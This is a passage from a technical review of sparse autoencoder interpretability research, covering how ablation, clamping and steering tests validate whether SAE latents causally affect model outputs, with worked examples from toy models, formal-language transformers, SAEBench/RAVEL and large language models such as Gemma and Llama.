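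The toy model in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* illustrates two other problems: a latent that is inactive on the test inputs, and steering in the wrong direction. The model compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. The paper compares a good TopK SAE, with 4 active latents per input, and a degraded one with 13. A feature counts as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with some decoder direction is at least 0.90. The test then presents each recovered feature on its own and zeroes the matching latent.

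The good SAE recovered all 22 features, but for 2 of them the matching latent was never active when the feature was present, so zeroing it did nothing. In the degraded SAE, the same happened for 3 of 18 recovered features, or 4 of 19 on a different build of the software. These figures are corrected, whereas the abstract's 77% comes from an earlier run and covers all 22 best matches, most of which were too poor to count as recovered. The degraded SAE recovered only about 11% of the features in the earlier experiments, so the number of recoveries is also unstable. None of these rates should be applied to real models.

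All five failures on the main build have the same explanation. The toy model stores some pairs of features in opposite directions, and the SAE learned one latent for each pair. The encoder never outputs a negative value, so the latent is active for one feature and inactive for the other. But because the matching rule ignores the sign, it counts the latent as recovering both features. These latents do have causal effects, and a rule that took the sign into account would have rejected all five matches.

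The sign matters for steering too. An early version of the code always pushed the matching latent upwards. In a test case where the latent pointed away from its feature, this pushed the output below zero, where a ReLU clipped it, so the measured effect was exactly 0. With the correct sign, steering worked even for the features that had failed the ablation test. For one of them, the target output rose by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. Checking how often the latent is active on inputs with the property, and steering in both directions, would catch these mistakes with little extra work.

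The paper also tries the audit on GPT-2 small, but too few concepts matched a latent to give a useful rate. Only 7 of 83 did, even with the threshold lowered to 0.50, and one of the 7 matched latents was never active on its concept.

### How an inert latent can look causal

Clamping and steering can push activations outside the range that the model produces on real inputs, so an effect that appears only at extreme strengths is weak evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues avoided this problem by copying the latent's values from clean events into noisy ones, and vice versa. Neither edit affected the direction head more than the control edits did.

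An edit can also damage the model's computation in general, so a larger error after an edit does not by itself show that the model uses the property the latent correlates with. In the neutrino SAE, the average value of one latent rises strongly with brightness, and zeroing it increased the direction error by 15° on bright, clean events and 11° on dim, clean ones. But the error increased whether the researchers scaled the latent up or down, and it was lowest at the natural value. They conclude that the latent supports the representation as a whole and that the direction head does not treat it as a measure of brightness.

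That curve is weaker evidence than it seems. The error would increase if the intervention damaged the head's computation, but also if the head relied on an accurate value for brightness and the intervention set it too high or too low. An output that can move in either direction is more informative. The second head's predicted error is such an output, and it changed steadily in one direction as the latent's value rose. The better evidence against the brightness label is that the latent hardly distinguishes individual bright events from dim ones, scoring 53% where chance is 50%.

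In language models, general damage should worsen predictions on text unrelated to the label, so the experimenter should measure the effect there too. Damage can also mislead a test of several latents. In one of the four neutrino SAEs, ablating the family of clean latents changed the direction head's output by about 10°, and the researchers traced this change to a damaging latent in the family.

Large edits tend to have large effects whatever they represent, so the control is an edit of the same size that uses other latents. Matching latents on how often they are active does not ensure that the edits are the same size, because two latents can be active equally often but contribute very different amounts to the activation. This is probably why the control sets for the 194-latent family did so much damage. A better match would also account for the average length of z_j d_j.

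### A hand-built dictionary as a yardstick

To judge a whole dictionary, we need to know how well a good one could do. Makelov and colleagues built a standard of comparison for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. In this task, given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the attention heads involved (the components that move information between positions) and the attributes they use: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John), and which of the two names comes first.

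For each value of each attribute, they averaged the activation a over prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average ā:

u(Mary) = E[a | indirect object is Mary] − ā

The reconstruction â is the sum of ā and the three vectors that apply to a prompt. Subtracting u(Mary) and adding u(Mike) is meant to change the indirect object from Mary to Mike.

They then tested hand-built dictionaries and SAEs in the same way. Let D(v) be the average logit difference between the two names when v replaces the activation. Two scores measure whether the reconstruction contains the information that the task needs:

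sufficiency = D(â) / D(a)

necessity = 1 − |D(ā + a − â) − D(ā)| / |D(a) − D(ā)|

The first score is close to 1 if the model does the task equally well on the reconstruction. The second is calculated after removing the reconstruction, which leaves only the average and the error term. It is close to 1 if the model then does no better than with the average alone. If D is 3.3 normally, 0.3 with the average and 0.9 with the average plus the error term, the necessity score is 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8, so the error term holds a fifth of the useful information by this measure.

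Standard SAEs, with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty, did well on both scores when trained on prompts from the task, but not when trained on general web text. Even the SAEs trained on the task prompts did poorly when the researchers used them to edit one attribute at a time. For each edit, the researchers removed or added at most two latents in total, choosing those that brought the activation closest to that of a prompt with the new attribute. They counted an edit as accurate if the model then gave the same answer as it did with that prompt's actual activation.

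Accuracy alone would reward a dictionary with a separate latent for every combination of names and order. Swapping one latent for another would then replace the whole activation, and the edit would succeed without separating the attributes at all. To detect this, Makelov and colleagues gave each active latent a weight,

weight_j = z_j d_j · (â − b_dec) / ‖â − b_dec‖²

The weights add up to 1, so the total weight of the latents an edit removes measures how much of the reconstruction it discards. TopK SAEs, and to a lesser extent gated SAEs (which decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly), came close to the hand-built dictionary on accuracy and weight together. Standard SAEs were much worse. A control SAE whose decoder kept its random starting directions was also much worse than the trained one.

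The first version of the study, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) under the same title, concluded that SAEs fall short of hand-built dictionaries. It used only standard SAEs, so the newer result depends on the newer types and on a more careful choice of SAE. The newer result also depends on training the SAE on prompts from the task. In the first version, SAEs trained on web text often needed changes to 32 or more latents for a noticeable effect, and they did no better than task SAEs with random decoder directions. People mostly use SAEs trained on general text, so the good results may not carry over to those SAEs.

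The first version also gives a real example of the bias that squared error should produce. At one attention head, ablating either the indirect object's name or the subject's name changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The SAEs learned many latents for individual indirect objects but few for subjects, whose vectors are slightly shorter. When the researchers shrank the indirect-object vectors in the activations, more latents for subjects appeared.

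### RAVEL and SAEBench

SAEBench is a set of eight tests that Karvonen and colleagues applied to more than 200 SAEs of seven types. The most relevant test here is RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models), which measures whether an edit can change one fact about something without changing the others. For example, the edit should make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

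The SAE encodes the activations at "Paris" and "Tokyo". A trained mask determines which latents at "Paris" take their values from "Tokyo". The SAE decodes the result, and the model continues from there. The cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, the isolation score measures how often the other facts stay the same, and the disentanglement score is their average. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, did best on this test even though their reconstructions were slightly worse than those of other types.

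Two other SAEBench tests, Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation, also zero latents, but they measure the effect on a separate classifier trained on the activations. They never run the rest of the language model, so they cannot show that a latent is causal in the sense used here. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found other faults. When the tests ablated 500 latents, scores on both fell as the SAEs trained. On synthetic activations with known features, Spurious Correlation Removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

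RAVEL is more reliable, provided that people use its disentanglement score, which averages the cause and isolation scores. Chanin ran it five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Two single-run cause scores would have to differ by about 0.075 for the difference to be reliable, compared with 0.004 for the disentanglement score. The average can be this stable only if the isolation score falls when the cause score rises, presumably because the mask balances the two differently in each run. When Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs, each of three training seeds produced a different winner on the cause score, while the disentanglement score detected a small real difference. RAVEL needs a real language model, so researchers can't check it on synthetic activations in the same way.

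### Comparison with random dictionaries

A dictionary might get a good score simply because it has tens of thousands of directions to choose from. To test this, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with part of each SAE fixed at, or held close to, its random starting values. These are the RAVEL disentanglement scores for BatchTopK SAEs, mostly with 160 or more active latents:

| SAE | RAVEL score |
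| --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.72–0.74 |
| Random decoder, trained encoder | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random encoder, trained decoder | 0.63 |
| Decoder directions kept at a cosine of at least 0.8 with random ones | up to 0.78 |

They conclude that RAVEL cannot distinguish learned directions from random ones. That conclusion is too strong for fully random decoders, which scored at least 0.10 lower than the fully trained SAE. This gap is much larger than the noise Chanin measured on another SAE for the same layer.

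The conclusion depends mainly on the last row of the table, where the decoders are not very random. If r is a latent's random starting direction and t is any direction perpendicular to it, both of length one, the constraint allows the decoder direction 0.8r + 0.6t, which has a cosine of 0.6 with t. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the decoder can still learn a lot. Even so, the result is a useful warning that an SAE can match or beat a fully trained one on RAVEL when at least 64% of the squared length of every decoder direction is arbitrary.

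Even a fully random decoder scored around 0.6, probably because the mask can combine many latents into a useful edit. Makelov and colleagues allowed only two latents per edit, and their random decoder did much worse than the trained one. They used a different model and task, so the comparison is only suggestive. But anyone who reports an editing score should put a random dictionary through the same selection and mask training, and anyone who makes a claim about single latents should test it by editing only one or a few.

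Correlational scores separated the dictionaries less well than RAVEL did. The SAE with nearly random decoder directions scored 0.88 for latent interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. With 225 active latents, the SAE with a fully random decoder and the trained SAE both scored 0.70 at detecting concepts from a single latent.

### Fair measures for comparing dictionaries

If one dictionary was trained to optimise a measure and another was not, that measure cannot show which is better. For example, an end-to-end SAE is trained to preserve the model's output when its reconstruction replaces the activation. A low KL divergence between the outputs with and without the replacement means that the training worked, but the individual latents may still not do what their labels suggest. Comparing this SAE with a standard one on squared error would be just as unfair, because the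 standard SAE was trained to reduce that error. Testing on new text does not solve the problem, because it only checks whether the result generalises to other inputs.

The choice of measure can change the ranking. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that end-to-end SAEs scored notably lower on RAVEL than other SAEs with a similar prediction loss. In the neutrino study, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained two SAEs only to preserve the direction head's output. As expected, 16 latents in one SAE and 11 in the other had larger effects than the controls. None of them passed validation for any of the physical concepts tested. This second result is more informative because the training objective did not involve those concepts.

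Steering comparisons have a different problem because the steering strength is arbitrary. Suppose that at strength 10, latent A raises the log-probability of a target word by 1.0 and latent B raises it by 0.6, but A's edit causes a KL divergence of 0.5 and B's only 0.1. A's larger effect may just come from disturbing the model more.

For small strengths α, the log-probability of the target changes by about gα, where g is a constant for each latent. The KL divergence is about ½Fα², where F is another constant. It has no linear term because it is at its minimum, zero, when there is no edit. If we allow every latent the same divergence κ, the strength is √(2κ/F) and the effect on the target is

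g √(2κ/F)

Doubling the length of a decoder direction doubles g and quadruples F, so this quantity stays the same. In the example, reducing A's divergence to 0.1 means multiplying its strength by √(0.1/0.5), or about 0.45. Its effect then falls to about 0.45, so B is the better latent for steering.

These approximations fail for stronger edits, so the experimenter has to search for the strength that gives the chosen divergence on held-out prompts. Making the edits equally long in activation space is a poor substitute, because edits of equal length can disturb the model by very different amounts. For example, Braun and colleagues found a high-variance direction in GPT-2 small that hardly affects the output. Even at equal divergence, one latent may cause errors that build up over a long passage, so a comparison of steered text also needs a measure of fluency.

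## Inert latents in models trained on formal languages

Nobody knows every variable that an ordinary language model needs, so it is hard to say what a given latent should do. A formal language is a set of strings that follow explicit rules, so a researcher can work out which variables determine the next symbol. If a latent tracks one of these variables, the rules help predict what should happen when that latent changes. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) tested SAEs on three such languages. They found latents that matched the variables closely, but clamping those latents had almost no effect. They concluded that SAE training should reward causal effects directly.

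### Three grammars and their models

The first language, Dyck-2, consists of balanced strings of round and square brackets, such as ([])(). The correct closing bracket depends on whether the most recent bracket still open is round or square. The *depth* is the number of brackets still open.

The second language, Expr, is arithmetic with each operator written before its arguments. Operators take one, two or three arguments, and the digits 0 to 9 take none. The key variable is the number of expressions still needed to complete the string. This count starts at 1, and a symbol with n arguments adds n − 1 to it. In "bin 3 un 7", where "bin" takes two arguments and "un" takes one, the count after each symbol is 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the string is complete.

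The third language is a simplified English with six parts of speech and ten words in each. A sentence has a subject, a verb and sometimes an object, and only a noun can follow an adjective.

For each language, Menon and colleagues trained a transformer with two blocks and a 128-dimensional residual stream. More than 99% of the strings these models generated were valid. The SAEs reconstructed the output of the first block, using between 128 and 1,024 latents and either an L1 penalty or TopK.

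### Latents that match the grammar

Menon and colleagues inspected latents by hand, proposed labels, and measured how well each label correlated with the latent's value. These are some of the latents they found in TopK SAEs:

| Label | Language | Latents in the SAE | Active latents allowed (k) | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly one more expression needed | Expr | 256 | 16 | 0.972 |
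| Adjectives | English | 1,024 | 128 | 0.985 |
| Verbs | English | 1,024 | 128 | 0.964 |
| Adverbs | English | 1,024 | 128 | 0.999 |
| Conjunctions | English | 1,024 | 128 | 0.932 |
| Depth of 11 or more | Dyck-2 | 1,024 | 128 | 0.924 |

Other Dyck-2 latents linked pairs of brackets: the latent's value at an opening bracket determined its value at the matching closing one.

Menon and colleagues take the Expr latent as strong evidence that the model keeps a count, because finding the same positions without counting would need a much more convoluted procedure. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the second block reads the count from this latent.

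### Clamping the latents

To test the adjective latent, Menon and colleagues had the model generate sentences from scratch. At every token, they encoded the first block's output, fixed the latent at a chosen value, and passed the decoded result to the second block in place of the original activation. They used eleven evenly spaced values from −v to v, where v is the latent's largest value in a sample of 1,280 strings. The mix of parts of speech and the share of grammatical sentences hardly changed, even though a high value should make nouns more common, since only a noun can follow an adjective. The latents for verbs, adverbs and conjunctions gave similar results.

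To test the Expr latent, they clamped it at −v, 0 and v while the model completed four strings, which needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions. They expected a high value to make the model generate just one more expression and a low value to make it generate more than one or stop at once, or the reverse if they had the sign wrong. In all twelve runs, the model generated exactly the number needed.

These tests are demanding in one respect, because they include negative values, which the latent never takes on real inputs. Even clamping it to those values had no visible effect.

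### How much the reconstructions preserve

The edited activations lack the SAE error term, so a null result means little if the reconstruction alone already breaks the model. Menon and colleagues measured the percentage of generated strings that were valid when the reconstruction replaced the activation. The figures are averages over dictionary sizes and sparsity settings:

| Normalization | Dyck-2, L1 | Dyck-2, TopK | Expr, L1 | Expr, TopK | English, L1 | English, TopK |
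| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.01 | 49.27 | 33.31 | 99.88 | 0.29 | 92.46 |
| Inputs and decoder directions, with an extra learned offset | 0.0 | 3.48 | 6.50 | 69.14 | 1.13 | 50.12 |
| Inputs only | 0.01 | 50.02 | 0.06 | 99.76 | 0.01 | 80.79 |
| Inputs and reconstructions | 0.0 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

Menon and colleagues clamped latents from TopK SAEs without normalization. For Expr, these SAEs averaged 99.88%, so practically every one preserved valid output, and a null result there is worth interpreting. The same is probably true for English. The 49.27% average for Dyck-2 could come from a mix of good and useless SAEs, but this matters less because Menon and colleagues report no clamping results for the bracket latents. In most of the L1 SAEs, a null result would be uninformative because the model produced almost no valid output even before clamping.

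They say they looked for latents only in SAEs with good reconstructions, but they don't give a reconstruction figure for each SAE. The measure is also strict, because one wrong symbol makes a whole string invalid. If each symbol had a 98.6% chance of being acceptable, only about half of 50-symbol strings would be valid.

### The counter latent

The Expr result comes from a fairly sparse SAE with excellent reconstructions, but the prediction was not very specific. For a string that needs four more expressions, a low clamp should make the model generate "more than one", which it does anyway. If a high value means that one expression is left, only five of the twelve runs contradict the prediction. The number of generated expressions is also a coarse measure, since a clamp could shift the logits noticeably without changing that number.

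Under this grammar, the model also does not need this latent to predict the next symbol. As long as at least one expression is needed, the next symbol is a digit or an operator, with the same probabilities whether the count is 1 or 8. The prediction changes only when the count reaches zero and the string must end. Knowing that the count is 1 could help one step later, because a digit would then complete the string, but the second block could instead compute the new count by using attention to add up the symbols' contributions. The latent may therefore be an accurate by-product of a count that the model does use.

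### The adjective latent

The prediction is much clearer for English, which also has a positive control. When Menon and colleagues trained SAEs with an additional loss term meant to encourage causal effects, clamping a single adjective latent did make nouns more common, so their procedure can detect an effect of this kind. They have no such control for Expr or Dyck-2, where the modified SAEs produced no interpretable latents.

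The model must distinguish adjectives from other words, or it could not follow them with nouns so reliably. If the adjective latent has no effect, the second block is probably getting this information from other latents. This is plausible because the SAE could use up to 128 active latents to reconstruct a 128-dimensional activation. With 1,024 latents and only ten adjectives in the vocabulary, individual words could also have their own latents. Setting the general adjective latent to zero would leave those unchanged, and setting it high on a verb would add evidence of an adjective without removing any evidence of a verb.

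The SAEs with the additional loss term had 15 latents for adjectives, 5 for verbs and 13 for adverbs, and Menon and colleagues also clamped these in groups. In the standard SAEs, they clamped one latent at a time. Clamping every latent in a standard SAE that correlates with adjectives would better test whether the SAE contains a causal representation of adjectives.

The edit may also have been small, especially if the latent is only one of many small contributors to the activation. Comparing the length of the edit with that of the whole activation would show whether it was.

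### Variables that attention reads

Menon and colleagues suggest that attention handles the counts and stacks in Expr and Dyck-2. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes a hand-written algorithm for bracket languages in which the first layer computes the depth at each position, and the second layer's attention uses the depth to find the matching opening bracket. The depth affects the output only by determining which positions the second layer attends to.

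Clamping can be a poor test of such a variable. Attention scores each available position by comparing its *key* vector with the current position's *query* vector, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. If a latent affects only the keys, clamping it to the same value everywhere adds the same amount to every score (ignoring normalization), which leaves the weights unchanged. The output would be the same at every clamped value, even if the model normally relied on the latent differing between positions. A comparison with an unclamped run would still reveal the loss of those differences.

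Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied this more directly in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, using linear probes instead of SAEs. Their two-layer models predicted closing brackets almost perfectly, even when the opening bracket was at least ten positions away. A probe could recover the depth from the residual stream with a correlation of 0.67, but removing the directions it used did not reduce accuracy on harder versions of the task. Removing two directions that encoded distance in the bracket structure also had no effect, although removing two random directions lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 97 points when they stopped the second layer from attending to the matching opening bracket, but by only 1.4 points when they blocked a random position instead.

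The probe directions may still matter. When Sharma and colleagues removed them from the queries and keys, the share of attention on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They had taken the directions from the final layer's output, where attention has already found the bracket, so removing them there may have been too late. However, the evidence for their role in attention is weaker than it looks, because the reported results include no comparison with random directions. In the residual stream, removing just 8 random dimensions out of 64 lowered accuracy by 49 points.

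In another bracket task, depth does affect the output. The strings interleave several types of bracket, each of which must balance separately, and a one-layer model predicts which symbols may come next. Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) showed in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* that linear probes could recover depth. In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) then removed a single depth direction from the final hidden states. This reduced the share of fully correct strings to almost zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

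The difference is probably due to the task and where the edit was made. In Singh's task, a closing bracket is allowed exactly when the depth for its type is above zero. Only a linear output layer follows the edit, and it can compute the answer directly from the depth. In Sharma and colleagues' task, the depth alone does not determine which type of bracket to close.

Menon and colleagues' clamping results support only the conclusion that a latent can correlate almost perfectly with a variable that matters, yet have no visible effect when clamped alone. They do not show that the model ignores counts or parts of speech. The study lists ten labelled latents and reports interventions on five, each tested individually, which is too little evidence for the appendix's claim that most of the latents have no causal effect.

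### Sensitivity to training and the parallel from vision

How well an SAE preserved valid output also depended on its training settings. For Expr, TopK SAEs with normalized inputs preserved valid output 99.76% of the time, but normalizing the reconstructions as well reduced this to zero. No normalization method was best for every language.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (*Projecting Assumptions*, 2025) found one reason for this sensitivity when they trained new models on the same English grammar. The activations for different parts of speech varied along different numbers of dimensions, so a TopK SAE needed a different k to reconstruct each part of speech well. Any single k will be too small for some words or too large for others, and when it is too large, the spare latents may duplicate information.

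Menon and colleagues compare their results with earlier work on images, where researchers wanted *disentangled* representations. In these, each coordinate tracks one factor, such as an object's shape or colour. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that learning such representations from unlabelled data is impossible without *inductive biases*, which are assumptions that favour some solutions over others. For example, suppose that images depend on two independent factors, a and b, each with a standard normal distribution. The mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and have the same distribution. A generator could use either pair to produce the same images with the same frequencies, so nobody can tell from the images which pair is the true one.

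They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. On average, the loss function explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. The loss function and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Reconstruction error and other scores that need no labels did not reliably identify the good models.

The theorem applies only loosely to SAEs. It allows the factors to be mixed in any nonlinear way, whereas an SAE assumes that activations are sums of a few fixed directions. Those assumptions are inductive biases, and Locatello and colleagues note that independent factors can be recovered when the mixing is linear and the factors are not Gaussian. The theorem also concerns the factors that generated the data, which a network may or may not use. Its more practical lesson is that extra information can help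 choose between solutions that fit the data equally well. Later work on images got this information from pairs of related images, such as nearby video frames, and Menon and colleagues adapted the idea by pairing tokens from the same string.

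## What interventions on latents show in large language models

In Menon and colleagues' small models, clamping an accurately labelled latent had no visible effect on the output. In tests on large language models, however, many latents have effects that follow from the model's weights, and ablating a few of them together can make a model fail a task. Names based on the texts that activate a latent are still a poor guide to its effects.

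### Effects predicted from the weights

Liu and Deng predict what a latent does without running the model on any text. For each latent j they give every token t in the vocabulary two scores. The prediction score is the latent's logit-lens score for that token. The recognition score estimates how strongly the token activates the latent:

recognition = e_j · E_t

Here E_t is the token's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. Liu and Deng call a latent semantic (we might say *token-coherent*) if its top ten tokens resemble each other in spelling and in embedding, and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. One such latent in Gemma-2-9B has "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice" among its top predictions.

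An average of 24.0% of latents per layer in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B pass all three criteria, judged by the prediction scores. These figures depend heavily on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median for the layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so half the latents in that layer pass each criterion by construction. In that layer, 12.5% would pass all three if the criteria were independent, and 50% if they were identical.

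In Gemma-2, the share is high in the first and last layers and lower in between. In Llama-3.1-8B, it starts near zero and rises to over 50% in the last layer. Llama's share that passes by recognition scores starts high and is negligible after the first third of the model. Gemma-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, while Llama uses two different ones. Someone who applied only the logit lens to Llama would therefore conclude that its early latents are unrelated to tokens, when many of them recognise particular tokens.

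To check the predictions, Liu and Deng ablated 100 token-coherent latents in each of several layers, each on the prompt where its value is highest, and measured the change in the logit of the latent's own top token. As a control for each, they used a latent of matched norm from the same layer that was active at the same position but not token-coherent. The token-coherent latent had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. A fall of 0.8 in a token's logit cuts its odds by more than half.

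This is good evidence that later layers usually don't cancel what such a latent writes. But the test is favourable, because it uses the latent's strongest prompt and the token on which the weights predict the largest effect. The comparison also ignores the sign of the change. A control latent that mainly affects other tokens would look weak on this measure, so the result does not show that the other three-quarters of the dictionary has no effect.

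Some of those latents affect attention instead. Liu and Deng pass each decoder direction through the next layer's query and key matrices:

q_i = LN(d_i) W_Q

k_j = LN(d_j) W_K

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_head

Here d_head is the dimension of the head's queries and keys. If s_ij is high, a position where latent i is active tends to attend to positions where latent j is active. For example, i might be active on "speak" and j on country names. A softmax over all j simulates how latent i would divide its attention if each latent in the dictionary were the only one active at its own position.

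A latent counts as a query specialist if, in at least one head, it gives more than 95% of its simulated attention to ten latents. A latent is a key hub if the ten latents that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average. Both kinds occur at every depth in all three models. In 93–100% of pairs, ablating a query specialist changed the real attention pattern more than ablating its control did. The median ratio of the two effects was at least 43. For key hubs, the range was 88–98% of pairs and the median ratio was at least 9.

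The size of the edits may explain part of that ratio. Liu and Deng matched these controls on the length of the decoder direction, but the tested latent was at its highest value, while the control only had to be active. The experiment also measured changes in the next layer's attention, which might not affect the model's output. Still, it confirms that a latent can have a specific and predictable effect that no list of tokens would reveal.

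Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested a narrower group of latents on ordinary text. They selected latents whose decoder direction is close to one token's embedding and much less close to any other's. At most about 1% of the latents in a layer meet this criterion. They then ablated each latent wherever it was active in 4,096 passages and averaged the change in that token's logit. As controls, they used other latents from the same SAE whose average value when active was within a factor of two of the tested latent's.

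The logit fell significantly more than with the controls in 178 of 208 layers, counting a layer once for each SAE family tested on it. But the typical effect was small. In six of the seven combinations of model and SAE family, the median change was between −0.002 and −0.027, which lowers the token's odds by less than 3%. The averages were larger, especially in late layers, because a minority of latents had much stronger effects.

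### Whether a causal role belongs to the model or the dictionary

Cho and colleagues also argue that the causal role of a latent depends on the SAE it comes from. They compare three families: GemmaScope and LlamaScope, which are public collections of SAEs for Gemma and Llama models, and a set of BatchTopK SAEs trained by the research community. These are their results for the seven combinations tested at nearly every layer:

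| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Median change in logit | Latents whose token keeps its rank | Layers that disrupt a later layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.002 | 71% | 25 of 26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.005 | 68% | 25 of 25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.006 | 62% | 41 of 42 |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.003 | 91% | 24 of 26 |
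| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.027 | 68% | 24 of 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.374 | 98% | 10 of 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.003 | 96% | 11 of 32 |

The last two columns use the logit lens. A token keeps its rank if its position in the list of likely tokens at the edited layer is at most twice its position before the edit, or stays within a small minimum. Cho and colleagues conclude that LlamaScope latents are redundant, because other latents keep the token near its original rank, and that the model depends more on latents from the other two families.

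Contrary to the abstract, the experiments don't show this contrast on the same base model. LlamaScope was tested only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and the other two families in the table only on Gemma models, so the difference could come from the models. It is also doubtful that the Llama-3.1-8B latents are "redundant", since they have by far the largest median effect in the table. A token whose logit is far above the others can lose a lot of it and still keep its rank.

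Comparisons that hold the model fixed give a more modest result. In 627 cases, GemmaScope and BatchTopK both had a latent for the same token at the same layer of the same Gemma model. Ablating the BatchTopK latent disrupted later layers nearly twice as much on average, but the share of tokens that kept their rank was almost the same, at 67.5% and 65.6%. Individual cases could differ widely. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating the latent for "al" (as in "et al.") lowered that token's logit by 0.38 with GemmaScope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK.

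Cho and colleagues made an even cleaner comparison at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, using four TopK SAEs with the same dictionary size that differed only in how many latents could be active at once. With 100 active latents, ablating a single-token latent lowered its token's logit by an average of 0.036. With 75, 50 and 25, the average fall was 0.060, 0.094 and 0.152. The same model therefore appears to depend about four times as much on a latent when the activation is divided among 25 latents rather than 100. JumpReLU SAEs, which set a latent to zero unless its value exceeds a learned threshold, showed no such trend, so greater sparsity doesn't always have this effect.

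*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* gives similar evidence from groups of latents at layer 12 of the same model. In one task, the model has to apply a rule about invented words, such as "Every storpist is a stopin". For each SAE, the researchers selected the latents that were active at the final position on at least 90% of the prompts, with a similar requirement within groups of related prompts. Ablating all 78 of these latents in a ReLU SAE reduced accuracy from 100% to 71%. Ablating 22 in a TopK SAE reduced it to 47%, and ablating 20 in a Matryoshka SAE reduced it to 18%. Ablating random sets of the same size and similar activity left accuracy at 92–96% on average.

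The effect of ablating a latent can depend on the dictionary. Suppose an activation contains 6 units of a direction that raises the logit of "al". One dictionary assigns all 6 to a single latent, and another divides them equally between two latents with almost the same direction. Ablating one latent removes 6 units in the first case and 3 in the second. The dictionary determines how many units are removed, and the model determines how the output responds. So a claim that the model relies on a latent is about the model and the SAE together. Cho and colleagues sensibly advise repeating ablations when switching to another SAE.

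### Labels that fail to predict effects

Latents for single tokens are the easiest to name. Labels for broader behaviours, such as reasoning, are more likely to be wrong, even about which inputs activate the latent. To find reasoning latents, researchers often look for those that are more active on reasoning traces than on other text. But reasoning traces contain characteristic words, and a latent that responds to those words would also be selected.

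In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma and Liang (2026) tested whether candidate reasoning latents respond to reasoning or to tokens associated with it, using 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few of each candidate's associated tokens into text without reasoning activated 45–90% of the candidates, depending on the combination. For the remaining candidates, they used a language model to generate counterexamples, which included texts without reasoning that activated the latents and paraphrases of reasoning traces that kept the meaning but suppressed them.

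Ma and Liang offer a possible explanation, based on a simplified mathematical analysis. Reasoning varies in many ways between traces, while the words that accompany it are more stable and take up few dimensions, so a sparsity penalty favours keeping the stable part. If this is right, a better search among the latents of an existing SAE might not help much, because the SAE may have no single latent for reasoning.

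These tests examine only which inputs activate the latents. Steering with a latent for a word that often introduces reasoning might well make a model reason, since the model would continue as if that word had just appeared. The latent would then be causal, but the label "reasoning" would still be misleading, and a monitor that relied on the latent would miss reasoning that doesn't use the word.

Intervening on a latent may have side effects on other concepts even when its label accurately describes the inputs that activate it. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a grammar to generate English sentences with known values of voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or fantasy). They trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B for these sentences. By a standard correlational measure, most latents responded to only one of the four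 concepts, although each concept was spread over many latents. This seems to imply that steering with a latent should change only the concept it responds to.

To test this, they chose the latent with the highest attribution for each value of each concept, set it to five times its highest training value, and kept the SAE error term. Linear probes on the model's final layer then measured the evidence for every value of every concept. The *selectivity* of a latent is

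selectivity = |change in the target value| / Σ |change in a value of another concept|

where the sum runs over all values of the other three concepts. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, SAE type and training data. At 0.25, the unwanted changes add up to four times the intended one. They are spread over seven to nine other values, so a typical unwanted change was about half the size of the intended one. The best latents did much better, and some changed their target more than everything else combined.

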